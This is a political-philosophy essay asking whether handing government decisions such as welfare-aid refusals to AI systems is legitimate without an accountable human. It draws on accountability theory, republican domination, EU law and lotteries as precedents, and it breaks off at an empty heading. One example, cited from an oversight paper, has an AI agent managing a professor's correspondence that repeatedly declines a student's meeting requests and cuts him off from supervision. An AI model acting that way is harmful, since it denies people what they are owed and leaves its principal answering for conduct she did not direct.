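# Whether delegating decisions to AI systems is legitimate only if someone is accountable

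## The question and the terms it depends on

Governments use artificial intelligence to allocate healthcare and welfare, to track undocumented migrants and to inform decisions about who stays in jail before trial. A common objection is that when a system gets a case wrong, there seems to be nobody to blame. This objection has little to do with how often the systems are right. Many people think that nobody may hold this kind of power over others unless someone has to answer for it. The objection raises an old question in political philosophy about what entitles some people to decide matters for others. Philosophers call this entitlement legitimacy. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the question arises wherever some people can shape the prospects of others who cannot do the same to them, which would include a ministry using software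 as well as a king.

The aid-application case comes from Mainz, Munch and Bjerring's *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (2023). A government plans a law under which people with modest means can apply for monetary aid. It can employ officials to decide the applications, or it can install an AI system that decides each one by itself. Both will make mistakes, including wrongful refusals, in which a person who qualifies does not get the money that the law owes her. By stipulation, the officials and the system are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistake in about the same proportions, so any reason to prefer the officials must be something other than accuracy.

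If an official wrongly refuses an applicant, that official made the decision. Suppose instead that an AI system refuses her, and that the government that chose it could not reasonably have anticipated what it would do with her application. No official made the decision, and the system is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame. This is usually called a responsibility gap. Mainz and colleagues use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition. A gap occurs when an entity that can decide and act, but cannot be responsible, does something, no one else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. They grant that the natural first reaction is to prefer officials to the system, but argue that there is also some reason to welcome such gaps.

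### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the moral entitlement to make decisions that bind or seriously affect others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat it as a relation between those who wield a power and those subject to it, and point out that several parties can wield power through one automated system. In the aid-application case, the ministry needs this entitlement because it has power over applicants. The firm whose engineers chose what the system should predict and which errors it should avoid first may also have power over them, in which case it needs its own entitlement.

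Lazar distinguishes three questions about power: whether the right people hold it, whether they exercise it in the right way, and whether they use it for the right ends. Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the first, the "who" question. Lazar uses it for the second, the "how" question, and calls the right to hold power "authority". Either choice would settle part of the dispute by definition, since some philosophers think good results are enough to entitle someone to power. It is better to use "legitimacy" for the entitlement to power and leave open what that entitlement rests on. On an accountability-based account, power is legitimate only if someone is accountable for its exercise. On an outcome-based account, it is legitimate if it serves those subject to it better than the available alternatives would. On a procedural account, it is legitimate if those entitled to the power authorised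 its use and the holder exercises it in the right way.

Legitimacy is easily confused with justice, but a law can be legitimate and unjust. A parliament may be entitled to set the income limit for aid, for example, and set it unfairly low. Philosophers disagree about whether something can be just but illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls thought that just institutions are always legitimate, because legitimacy is the weaker requirement, whereas Philip Pettit thinks that a state can impose a just social order in an inappropriate way and so lack legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. Preventing murder was reason enough to enforce the law, but the regime that enforced it was still illegitimate. The example shows that a good decision can come from someone who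 had no right to make it, though it does not refute Rawls, whose claim is about whole institutions rather than single laws.

Apartheid also shows that a law can be legal without being legitimate. South Africa's parliament followed the proper procedure in passing the apartheid statutes, but most of the population had no vote for that parliament. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats legality as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. A statute requiring an AI system to decide all applications for aid would make the system's refusals lawful. It would not show that they are legitimate unless lawful enactment by a democratic parliament is enough for legitimacy, which a procedural account would have to argue.

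Most philosophers define authority as a right to issue commands, and many of them think a duty to obey comes with it. Joseph Raz holds that legitimate authority creates such a duty, while Ronald Dworkin held that a state might be permitted to issue commands that its citizens have no obligation to follow. Much of the classical literature is about this duty, so it fits the aid-application case badly. A refusal of aid gives the applicant no order to obey, but she can still ask by what right the office, or the machine, decided whether she could pay her rent.

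Finally, legitimacy can refer to what people believe. The German sociologist Max Weber defined it through people's belief that those who hold power over them are entitled to it, and social scientists have largely followed him. That belief is better called perceived legitimacy, because it can be false. Stone and Mittelstadt, who think writing on automation tends to mistake acceptance for entitlement, point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all seemed reputable until their misconduct came out. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) comes close to merging the two senses when he objects to opaque AI systems because the public cannot form "the beliefs that confer rightful authority". If beliefs conferred that authority, a government could make its aid system legitimate with a good advertising campaign. David Beetham's more careful view falls between the two senses. He holds that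 a power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is a stricter test than whether they believe it is legitimate and could not be settled by an opinion poll.

### Delegation

A body delegates when it lets another person, body or system exercise one of its powers. In a parliamentary democracy, most public power is delegated from voters to representatives, then to ministers, then to civil servants. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article on how to find accountability deficits in the European Union, says that political accountability runs along the same chain in the opposite direction. Delegating to an AI system adds a link to the end of the chain, and the worry is that accountability cannot run back from it.

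Some definitions of delegation include accountability, which settles the question in advance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines its subject as a set of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. By this definition, a ministry that hands its aid decisions to a system that cannot be accountable has not properly delegated them. The plainer sense of delegation is more useful here because it leaves open who, if anyone, is accountable once the power to decide is transferred.

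Three degrees of delegation matter for the aid office. The system may advise, by scoring each application before an official decides. It may decide subject to review, so that its refusal stands unless an official reconsiders it. Or it may make the final decision, with no official looking at the application before or after. The aid-application case is the third kind, because the system decides unilaterally.

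How far a decision is delegated to an AI system depends on how officials treat its output, even if the rules call that output advice. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether the credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA sells to banks count as decisions under European data protection law. The banks grant or refuse the loans, but the court ruled that the score itself was a decision because the national court had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Similarly, an aid officer who has four minutes per file and confirms every score has in effect delegated the decision to the system.

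*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) explains how this erodes responsibility. In what the paper calls ideal delegation, the system only carries out its user's will, and the user understands what she has handed over and keeps full responsibility for the result. Real offices fall short of this. In the paper's example, a public servant ranks job candidates with rating software because her managers encourage it and her schedule leaves no time for anything else. Nobody has trained her well enough to know that the tool does not suit this post. When asked for her reasons, she answers truthfully, but the reasons are bad. Blaming her would miss most of what went wrong, and her managers may owe the candidates no explanation at all. Because the software in this example only advises, the problem can arise without full automation, and requiring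 a human to make the final decision will not by itself remove it.

### Accountability and its neighbours

People use "accountability" for nearly anything good in government. Bovens narrows it to a relation that an observer could find, or fail to find, in a real institution. It has these elements:

- an actor, who may be a person or an organisation;
- a forum to which the actor owes an account, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office;
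- an obligation on the actor to explain and justify its conduct;
- the forum's opportunity to ask questions;
- the forum's power to pass judgement;
- the possibility that the actor will face consequences.

The last element was controversial, but Bovens keeps it because without it, being held to account would be no different from providing information. The consequences only have to be possible, so a minister who explains herself well and keeps her job was still accountable. Bovens writes of "consequences" instead of "sanctions" to include the ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but is good at getting people redress. The definition also excludes several things that are often called accountability. Publishing the aid system's source code is transparency, which may help a forum but does not create a particular forum that questions and judges. Consulting claimants' groups before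 the launch is participation. Writing strict instructions for the system is control in advance, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

Accountability depends greatly on who the forum is. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites the finding that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An aid office could be in the same position if it sends its minister monthly reports but sends applicants only a form letter.

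Accountability is closely related to causal responsibility, blame, legal liability and answerability. Answerability is the part of accountability that consists of giving reasons and information, without the consequences. Usage varies slightly. Bovens connects the word with the forum's questions, while *An Interactionist View of Accountability* applies it to the earlier step, where the actor explains itself, but neither includes sanctions.

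An ordinary mistake in an office with no computers shows how far these relations can spread. Suppose the aid law says that loans do not count as income, but the department's carelessly drafted manual tells staff to count all money received. An official follows the manual and refuses aid to a woman whose only money that month was a loan from her sister.

| Relation | What it asks | Who it is here |
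|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose conduct brought the refusal about? | The official, and whoever drafted the manual |
| Blame | Who had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame for it? | The drafter; probably not the official, who had no reason to doubt the manual |
| Legal liability | Who must put it right in law? | The department, which owes the woman her money |
| Answerability | Who owes reasons, and to whom? | The official and the department, to the woman |
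| Accountability | Who must explain the refusal to a forum that can impose consequences? | The department before a court; the minister before parliament |

No single person fills all five rows. And it takes only a small change to empty the second one. Let the statute be ambiguous, let the drafter read it as any competent lawyer would have, and let a court later read it the other way. Now there is nobody to blame for the refusal, in an office staffed entirely by human beings, although the department still has to defend itself in court and still has to pay. (Bovens notes that courts often turn to the organisation in just this way, to avoid having to work out which official did what.)

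That seems to show that accountability does not require a blameable agent, meaning someone who had enough control and knowledge to be fairly blamed for the particular decision. But Bovens himself reports the moral objection that when a chief, or any convenient member of staff, has to answer for everyone, the penalty may be out of proportion to what that person did, and that judging individuals by their own contribution is morally far more adequate. Someone who thinks accountability does require a blameable agent could add that consequences for people who do not deserve them are either unfair or merely ceremonial, and that a department that pays compensation out of taxes has not suffered anything.

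### The argument under test

With the terms in place, the objection to the AI system in the aid-application case becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Consequential power over others is legitimate only if someone is accountable for its exercise.
2. Accountability requires a blameable agent.
3. Delegation to an AI system leaves no blameable agent.

If all three premises are true, and deciding who gets aid is a consequential power, then delegating that decision to an AI system is illegitimate. The first two premises are about power and accountability in general, so a jury or a lottery can be a counterexample to them just as an AI system can.

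Each premise has defenders, though few people assert all three explicitly. Engin and colleagues state the first almost exactly and much of the second. They hold that governing authority is legitimate only if "identifiable humans who can be sanctioned or removed" bear it. In their view, logging a system's outputs and auditing its performance makes it answerable, but that is not enough. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) likewise holds that a bureaucracy keeps its democratic legitimacy only by attributing all responsibility to human moral agents, who must have both discretion and reason to fear punishment. It rejects the third premise, however, because it considers such lines of responsibility feasible after a bureaucracy adopts AI.

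The case for the third premise begins with the system itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a definition much like that of Bovens and finds that too often people cannot question today's AI or enter into a discussion with it, "let alone sanction it". An AI engineering manager quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) said, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Lechterman discusses, argue that one can sanction a system by modifying or deleting it. Perhaps this is a sanction in the sense that it is a consequence, but they agree that the system is not responsible for wrongdoing, so their point challenges the second premise rather than this part of the third. The harder part of the case concerns the people around the system. An engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* thought it difficult to single out any one person, because the systems are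 probabilistic. That is evidence of how the matter looks to people in the trade, but it does not settle whether anyone is in fact to blame.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) challenges the second premise by separating owing an answer from deserving blame. In its example, the head of a research group has an AI agent handle her correspondence, and the agent cuts a student off from supervision by repeatedly declining meetings. The student is entitled to demand an answer. The head may justify what happened by showing that it wasn't wrong, or excuse it by accepting that it was wrong but showing that it would be unfair to blame her. Either way, she owes the answer because she had the opportunity to take precautions, whether or not she was at fault. The example shows that someone can be answerable without being to blame, but accountability in the full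 sense also requires possible consequences. Lechterman offers better support for that step with a point from Helen Nissenbaum's work on computing, that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines do without being responsible for it.

The phrase "someone is accountable for its exercise" is also ambiguous, which can make the argument look stronger than it is. It may mean that someone is accountable for each refusal, or that someone is accountable for how the office is run and so for the pattern of refusals it produces. The first premise is most plausible if it is about running the office, since nobody expects a minister to know every file. The third is most plausible if it is about each refusal, because nobody foresaw or controlled the individual refusal, while somebody certainly chose to install the system. If the premises use the phrase in different senses, the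 conclusion does not follow. Defenders of the argument have to choose one sense and show that all three premises are true in that sense.

People who judge legitimacy by outcomes deny the first premise. So do those who think power is legitimate if it is authorised and properly exercised, even if no one can be sanctioned afterwards. Those who think a person or an organisation can be accountable without being to blame deny the second premise, and those who trace a system's errors back to the people who built, chose or supervised it deny the third.

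## The case that legitimacy requires an accountable human

People who believe that power is legitimate only if someone is accountable for it usually point to what accountability achieves. It helps public bodies find their errors, deters officials from abusing their power and gets redress for people harmed by bad decisions. It also recognises that those people have a claim on the decision-maker, and it stops the powerful from dominating everyone else. Some of these purposes require only honest answers and others require consequences, but probably no more than one requires a person who deserves blame.

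### What accountability is for

An aid office that wants to find its wrongful refusals needs records, someone to compare them with the law, and the power to change a decision. Lechterman considers such checking the main job of accountability, and thinks it can begin only once the standards are settled. If nobody has decided whether a loan counts as income, no inquiry can establish that refusing the borrower was a mistake. Answerability is enough for this checking, and blame can even get in the way, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. American regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations to a scheme run by NASA. Engin and colleagues point out that a welfare system can also disadvantage a group across many decisions, even if each one is open to challenge. Finding that pattern takes statistics on the whole caseload,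 and identifying a culprit for any one refusal would not help.

Deterrence requires consequences and someone who wants to avoid them. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, people respond to penalties because they have lasting aversions to losing time, rank and liberty. A developer can make an AI system respond to incentives, but can just as easily remove the response or delete the memory it depended on. The paper compares deleting a system as punishment to swatting a fly, which nobody regards as holding the fly responsible.

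That is a good reason not to rely on punishing the system, but it is less clear how much wrongdoing there is to deter. A system that decides aid applications has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. Those with something to gain are the people who commission it, set its thresholds and decide whether to investigate its errors. It helps to know who they are, which is partly why Alexander Hamilton wanted a single American president whom the public could blame. But a fine or a lost election can also deter a department or a government, even when nobody has shown that a particular person was at fault.

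Blame is even less necessary for redress. The woman who was refused aid because of a loan from her sister needs her money, and the department can pay it whether or not anyone was careless. Since 1974 New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without asking who was at fault, and in exchange it has barred most lawsuits for damages. An explanation alone would not pay the woman's rent. She needs a body that can reverse the decision and has the funds to compensate her. Lechterman calls the lack of such avenues for algorithmic decisions a glaring injustice. He also thinks a system cannot realistically be accountable to anyone else unless it is first accountable to its own designers and operators.

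The need for recognition is the strongest reason to require an agent who can be blamed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that holding someone accountable means addressing a demand to them that one has the authority to make. On this view, a department that sends a cheque to an applicant it wrongly refused still owes her an admission that it wronged her. Engin and colleagues similarly hold that legitimate authority must answer to someone who can be wronged by its failures, so a good overall accuracy figure is not enough. Both views specify who should receive the account, but not who should give it. Perhaps the applicant's resentment has to be directed at somebody, but institutions can also admit wrongs. In 2008 the Australian prime minister apologised to the Stolen Generations, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people whom earlier governments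 had taken from their families as children. Some people find such apologies hollow when no individual faces consequences for the wrong, and it is hard to say they are mistaken. At a minimum, recognition requires an answer to the applicant herself, which a minister's report to parliament may not provide.

### Domination and the kindly master

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom is the absence of domination, and that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, whether or not he ever does. On this view, accountability does more than reduce errors and abuse, because even a ruler who never erred or abused his power would dominate his subjects if he were unaccountable.

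Pettit imagines a slave whose kindly master never beats her and lets her work, travel and marry as she likes. Pettit thinks she is plainly not free, because she needs her master's permission for everything she does, so he concludes that freedom is more than the absence of interference. She has no control over whether her master goes on treating her well, so she has reason to watch his moods, flatter him and keep quiet about what might annoy him.

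In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit applies the idea to the state. A state constantly interferes with people by taxing and punishing them. It avoids dominating them, and is legitimate, if they share equally in controlling how it interferes. To have this control, the people must have influence that pushes government in a direction they accept and doesn't depend on officials' willingness to listen. Merely being consulted is not enough. Elections, courts, ombudsmen and protest each provide some of this influence. As a rough test, a citizen who loses out from a decision should be able to put it down to tough luck, with no reason to see a hostile will at work against people like her.

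Suppose a minister installs a perfectly accurate aid system, so every applicant gets exactly what the law owes her. He could change its thresholds tomorrow, and no court, parliament or claimants' group could stop him, but he leaves them alone because he is a decent man. On Pettit's view, the minister still dominates the applicants because he holds this unchecked power over them.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Real slaves are unfree because even a kind master would probably punish some of the things they might do. If there were no chance of this, they say, the slave would be free, however objectionable her position. Pettit answers that on this view a slave could make herself freer by grovelling, since grovelling makes interference less likely. His answer is persuasive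 as far as it goes, because grovelling may get her better treatment but leaves her as dependent on her master as before.

If Pettit is right, legitimacy requires control by those subject to power, which overlaps only partly with accountability. Strict rules laid down in advance give people control, although they do not count as accountability under Bovens's definition. Conversely, the World Bank can be accountable to the governments that authorise it and still dominate the people its projects affect. Control does not require blame either, and the slave would gain very little from being able to blame her master if she could not stop him. Pettit also holds that only agents dominate, so being at someone's mercy differs from being exposed to bad weather. If the aid system has no will of its own, the people who might dominate applicants are those who can direct it. On his argument, those people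 must be subject to control, but a human need not decide each application.

### The non-delegable core

Engin and colleagues, who cite Pettit, do require an accountable human for some decisions. They distinguish a system with answerable outputs from a person who is accountable for using authority. They argue that she is accountable only if the authority is really hers, which requires an unbroken chain of authorisation between the people she represents and her decision. If a link is missing, she can only appear to take responsibility. They add that the people subject to the authority must be able to understand and shape it, and that a human must be able to correct its mistakes.

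The chain can break far from the decision. Engin and colleagues think it breaks when a state runs its systems on infrastructure it does not control, or trains them on data whose origin it cannot check. They also see a break in the United Kingdom's health service. Scotland and Wales run their own services, but the UK Parliament makes the rules on data protection and medical devices that govern the AI systems used in them. This standard seems too strict. Scottish voters elect members of both the Scottish and UK parliaments, and such overlapping powers are common in federal and devolved states. If every overlap broke the chain, very few governments would be legitimate, with or without AI.

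Engin and colleagues argue that no government can legitimately hand over a certain class of decisions to an algorithm. They call this class the non-delegable core. A decision belongs to it if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these decisions, a human being must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding". Supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards is not enough, and an AI system could at most advise. Engin and colleagues distinguish their claim from that of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. They leave open whether machines can judge as well as people, so no improvement in machine judgement would refute them. They expect improvement to make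 matters worse, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for officials to second-guess it and the more they defer to it. Their example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which progressively removed human review of automated debt notices.

One of the three objections they consider is that a system's decisions are human decisions if people design the rules it applies. They reply that the core consists of decisions that rules cannot settle in advance, and that writing a rule is not the same as deciding cases its author never imagined. This is a fair reply for decisions such as whether to take a child away from her parents. But under their definition, any of four grounds can place a decision in the core, and only one concerns the limits of rules. The reply does not cover refusing aid to someone whose income is above a fixed limit, a decision that may well involve a fundamental right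 but that a parliament can specify completely.

Another objection is that a second AI system could oversee the first. Engin and colleagues answer that this lengthens the chain of accountability without ending it in a person. They are right that a reviewing system cannot relieve anyone of responsibility. But it might find wrongful refusals that overworked officials would miss, and they recommend automated monitoring for similar reasons. If a minister commissioned both systems and answers for both, the chain still ends in a person.

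Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection is that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They concede this, but reply that such gains improve what the system does without settling who answers for it. The distinction is sound, but it defeats the objection only if it matters who answers, apart from the benefits of their answering. If accountability is valuable because it finds errors and gets people redress, a system that makes fewer errors and is easier to contest serves those purposes better. Engin and colleagues would have to rely on deterrence, recognition or domination, and show that these require a human to make the decision itself, even though humans already build and run the system. They also accept that a state fails the public if it turns down a system that would materially improve people's lives, so by their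 own account reserving a decision for humans can leave people worse off.

The argument has a further gap, because someone can be accountable for a decision without being present when it is made. Engin and colleagues write that before automation, a minister was personally responsible for every decision that officials made under her authority. She was not present for those decisions. If she could be accountable for a clerk's refusal of aid that she knew nothing about, it is unclear why she could not be accountable for an AI system's refusal.

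Their treatment of online content moderation makes this harder to explain. A single decision to remove a post usually falls outside the core, but they think millions of such decisions together can narrow public debate enough to threaten democracy. For this kind of harm, they require continuous monitoring by an institution that can correct the pattern, but not a human in each decision. If monitoring can make power legitimate when democracy is at stake, they need to explain why it could never do so when an applicant is refused and someone can reverse the decision within a week.

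### Is authorisation a human relationship?

The supposed difference between the clerk and the system is that only the clerk can be authorised. According to Engin and colleagues, the accountable agent must be human because "authorisation is structurally a human relationship". The argument for the core depends on this claim, but they support it only with citations, mainly to H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart thought that every legal system rests on a human practice, in which officials accept a shared rule for recognising what counts as law. His view puts humans at the top of the chain of authorisation, but it does not show that the agent at the bottom must also be human.

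Engin and colleagues first require a chain that connects decisions to the people represented, and later object that a chain terminating in an algorithm "has not been traced to anyone". The image of a chain makes the step between these claims look smaller than it is, because the claims concern opposite directions. The requirement concerns the upward direction. If an AI system refuses an aid application, one can trace its authority up through the ministry and parliament to the voters. The chain ends with a machine only if one traces it downwards, so the objection is true only in that direction.

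Some legislatures have already authorised computers to make decisions. Australia's social security legislation allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the department head's own. Being legal does not make this arrangement legitimate, but anyone who thinks authorisation is possible only between human beings should be able to explain what the Australian parliament tried and failed to do.

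They could have argued that authorising someone may involve more than permitting her to produce certain results. It may mean giving her an office with duties that she accepts and can then breach. A judge who takes a bribe breaches such a duty, but a faulty thermostat does not, because it never accepted one. If authorisation requires this kind of acceptance, nobody can authorise a system that is unable to take on a duty.

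This shows at most that the system does not hold an office. The ministry can reply that it never gave the system one, and only used it to carry out duties that the ministry still has. The strength of that reply depends on how far the ministry controls the system and can answer for it, which will vary between ministries. For now, the claim that authorisation is a human relationship is an assumption, and the prohibition on delegating core decisions is no stronger than that claim.

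### Officials who can be punished and officials who can refuse

*A Moral Agency Framework* bases its requirement of human responsibility on how a civil service works. Parliament passes laws, and the public needs to be able to trust officials to carry them out. Officials accept limits on their discretion and set aside their own convictions in return for secure jobs and little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Superiors can enforce this bargain because officials care about their jobs and their liberty, so the paper requires that the people responsible have something to lose. It also requires that they have some discretion, because an official without any is what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control.

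*A Moral Agency Framework* uses the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistake a machine for the responsible party. An example is an aid officer who tells an applicant that "the computer decided" and believes that this settles who is responsible. The paper attributes ethics sinks to bad design and holds that better design can avoid them. Officials need clear lines of accountability and a way to verify that a system is working correctly, but they do not need to understand its internal workings. For example, if a system highlights the disputed points in two documents, an official can read both documents and check whether it found the right ones.

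The paper claims, too optimistically, that such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy whose laws and decisions people can read. An official can check whether a refusal applied the income limit correctly, but not whether a particular applicant will commit fraud next year, as a system might predict. At best she can find out how often similar predictions have come true. That might meet the paper's standard, which requires only verification within a stated range of certainty, but it would be little comfort to the applicant.

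This standard is much weaker than the non-delegable core. It seems to allow an AI system to decide aid applications on its own, as long as officials can verify its decisions and someone with control over it faces consequences. The paper's description of the civil service also makes it hard to insist on a blameable agent for each decision. If officials carry little blame for following the rules, and elected politicians' responsibility for everything is, in the paper's words, a "useful fiction", then bureaucracies were making decisions without such agents long before they used computers.

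Both papers mainly value officials as reliable links between voters and decisions. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, values them because they can resist orders. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025), he argues that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials object, demand justifications and delay, and judges block orders. Livermore thinks even an elected government should meet this resistance, because it protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Economists, by contrast, usually treat an agent who does not carry out a principal's wishes as a problem to solve.

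Suppose a minister wants to save money before an election by quietly refusing more of the people who qualify for aid. If four hundred officials decide the applications, he has to tell them, and some will object, leak the instruction or go on approving claims. If an AI system decides, he may need to persuade only the engineer who can change its approval threshold. This argument depends on many people being able to refuse the minister's instruction. It does not require that anyone deserve blame for denying a particular claim, or that humans make better decisions on an ordinary day.

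Livermore does not think it is enough to put one human into each decision, and he dismisses a "legion of isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" as merely formal human control. He uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support institutions where people still argue and resist, and "algoarchy" for systems in which nobody is left to resist. He accepts some use of algorithms in government. Albania plans to have an AI system choose the suppliers for public contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year, and he thinks this may be defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem. But he worries that it could take away a form of local political power, since officials sometimes use contracts to bring new communities into politics.

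*A Moral Agency Framework* raises a similar concern. It draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and that this variety helps keep the state stable. Replacing many of them with AI could reduce the variety and leave a bureaucracy less able to resist extreme policies.

Friction from human officials can also do harm. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. She was resisting state power, and her resistance harmed the couples she turned away. Human bureaucracies do not reliably resist tyranny either. The paper cites research on Germany to support the worry that a strong civil service can help a new government pursue evil aims.

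Livermore's argument also conflicts with the demand for an unbroken chain. An official who drags her feet is using power that voters did not authorise, and often nobody can trace what she did. If her resistance makes government more legitimate, then some power that nobody fully answers for is good for legitimacy. His argument therefore supports keeping people in government better than it supports the premise that power is legitimate only if someone is accountable for it. It also does not show that people must decide every case. A parliament could let a system decide aid applications and require several officials, whom the minister cannot easily dismiss, to approve any change to its thresholds.

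### Two provisions of European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

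A different exception matters for the aid office. It allows a national law to authorise fully automated decisions if the law contains suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not expressly require those safeguards to include human intervention. Even where Article 22 does guarantee human intervention, it may come only after the automated decision, which Engin and colleagues consider too late for decisions in the core.

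The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. The member states settled their position on the wider package in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations were still to come, so the existing rule remains in force.

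Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements concern control of the system. Article 14 does not make overseers answer to people who apply for benefits, and it would permit an AI system to decide applications while someone monitored it.

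Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 but was postponed by an amendment that, according to The National Law Review, entered into force six days earlier. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that decide benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. Until December 2027, a ministry that automates its aid decisions must comply with Article 22 but not Article 14.

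## Lotteries, randomly chosen assemblies, juries and secret ballots

Several institutions that long predate computers make serious decisions without leaving anyone to blame for the result. Some of them use chance, and sometimes the draw itself decides who gets a benefit or bears a burden. Barnett (2025), in *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, lists military conscription in the United States and Australia and places on medical degrees in Sweden and the Netherlands, and *Sortition* (2025) adds social housing and school places. In other cases, such as trial juries, the draw only picks the people who will hear the evidence and decide. Political theorists call this second use sortition. A lottery for school places is closer to the aid-application case than a jury is, because nobody makes up their mind about the particular applicant.

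### When the draw itself decides

In 2008 the state of Oregon had enough money to add about 10,000 low-income adults to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Nearly 90,000 people signed up, so the state drew names. People whose names were not drawn went without the insurance, which may have harmed their health, and nobody had decided which people they would be.

The usual defence of such a draw is that the claims are equally good and cannot all be met. An official choosing between equal claims could do so only on an irrelevant ground, such as liking one applicant's manner. The political theorist Peter Stone argues that lotteries have a sanitising effect because they exclude all reasons, including bad ones. On this view, part of a lottery's appeal is that nobody can be blamed for the result. If a loser could identify the person who made her lose, the draw would have been rigged.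 Oregon's lottery fits this defence only roughly, since some applicants were much sicker than others. The state chose to treat their claims as equal, and it could fairly be held accountable for that choice.

Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, holds that the losers are owed a reason to accept the result, and that equal chances beforehand give them one only if the result could easily have gone the other way. Suppose a school gives its last place to whichever of two children comes first in an old register that neither family has seen. As far as the parents know, each child has an even chance. But the order in the register was fixed before they applied, so nobody could truthfully tell the loser that she could easily have won. An AI system that would refuse the same application every time also fails this condition, even if its decision seems unpredictable to the applicant.

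A more basic difference is that applicants for aid do not have equal claims, because only some of them are legally entitled to money. If the ministry drew lots among everyone who applied, it would wrong the people who qualified and lost, even though the draw was fair. The AI system is meant to tell good claims from bad ones, so a refused applicant, unlike the loser of a fair lottery, can object that it got her claim wrong.

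Lotteries are therefore a precedent for automated decisions only when there is no good reason left to prefer one option over another, but that may happen more often than officials admit. Barnett cites Australian data on research funding in which 9% of proposals always won a grant, 61% never did and 29% sometimes did, depending on luck with the reviewers. For that last group, expert judgement was already partly a lottery, but without the guarantee of equal chances. Likewise, if an AI system's scores for two applicants differ by less than its margin of error, and there is money for only one, drawing lots might be fairer than following the scores.

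Even a fair lottery needs someone to answer for how it is run. On 1 December 1969 the United States drew birth dates to decide the order in which it would call up young men during the Vietnam War. Officials had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them badly, so men born late in the year tended to get low numbers and be called up earlier. Statisticians could show this because the government had published the full results, and officials changed the method for the next draw. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results of its annual visa lottery because a programming error had selected most of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. About 22,000 people had already learned that they had won. Some sued and lost, and the department held the draw again. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, Athens once shared out certain posts among its local districts,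 but changed the draw because the districts were selling the posts.

To check a lottery, people must be able to find out who was in it, why their claims counted as equal, and whether anyone could have predicted or steered the outcome. Nobody has to explain why a particular man's birthday came up first in a draft lottery. A well-audited lottery satisfies the premise that power requires accountability if that means accountability for how the institution is run. If the premise requires someone to account for each result, every lottery fails, and it becomes hard to explain why anyone accepts them.

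### Assemblies chosen by lot

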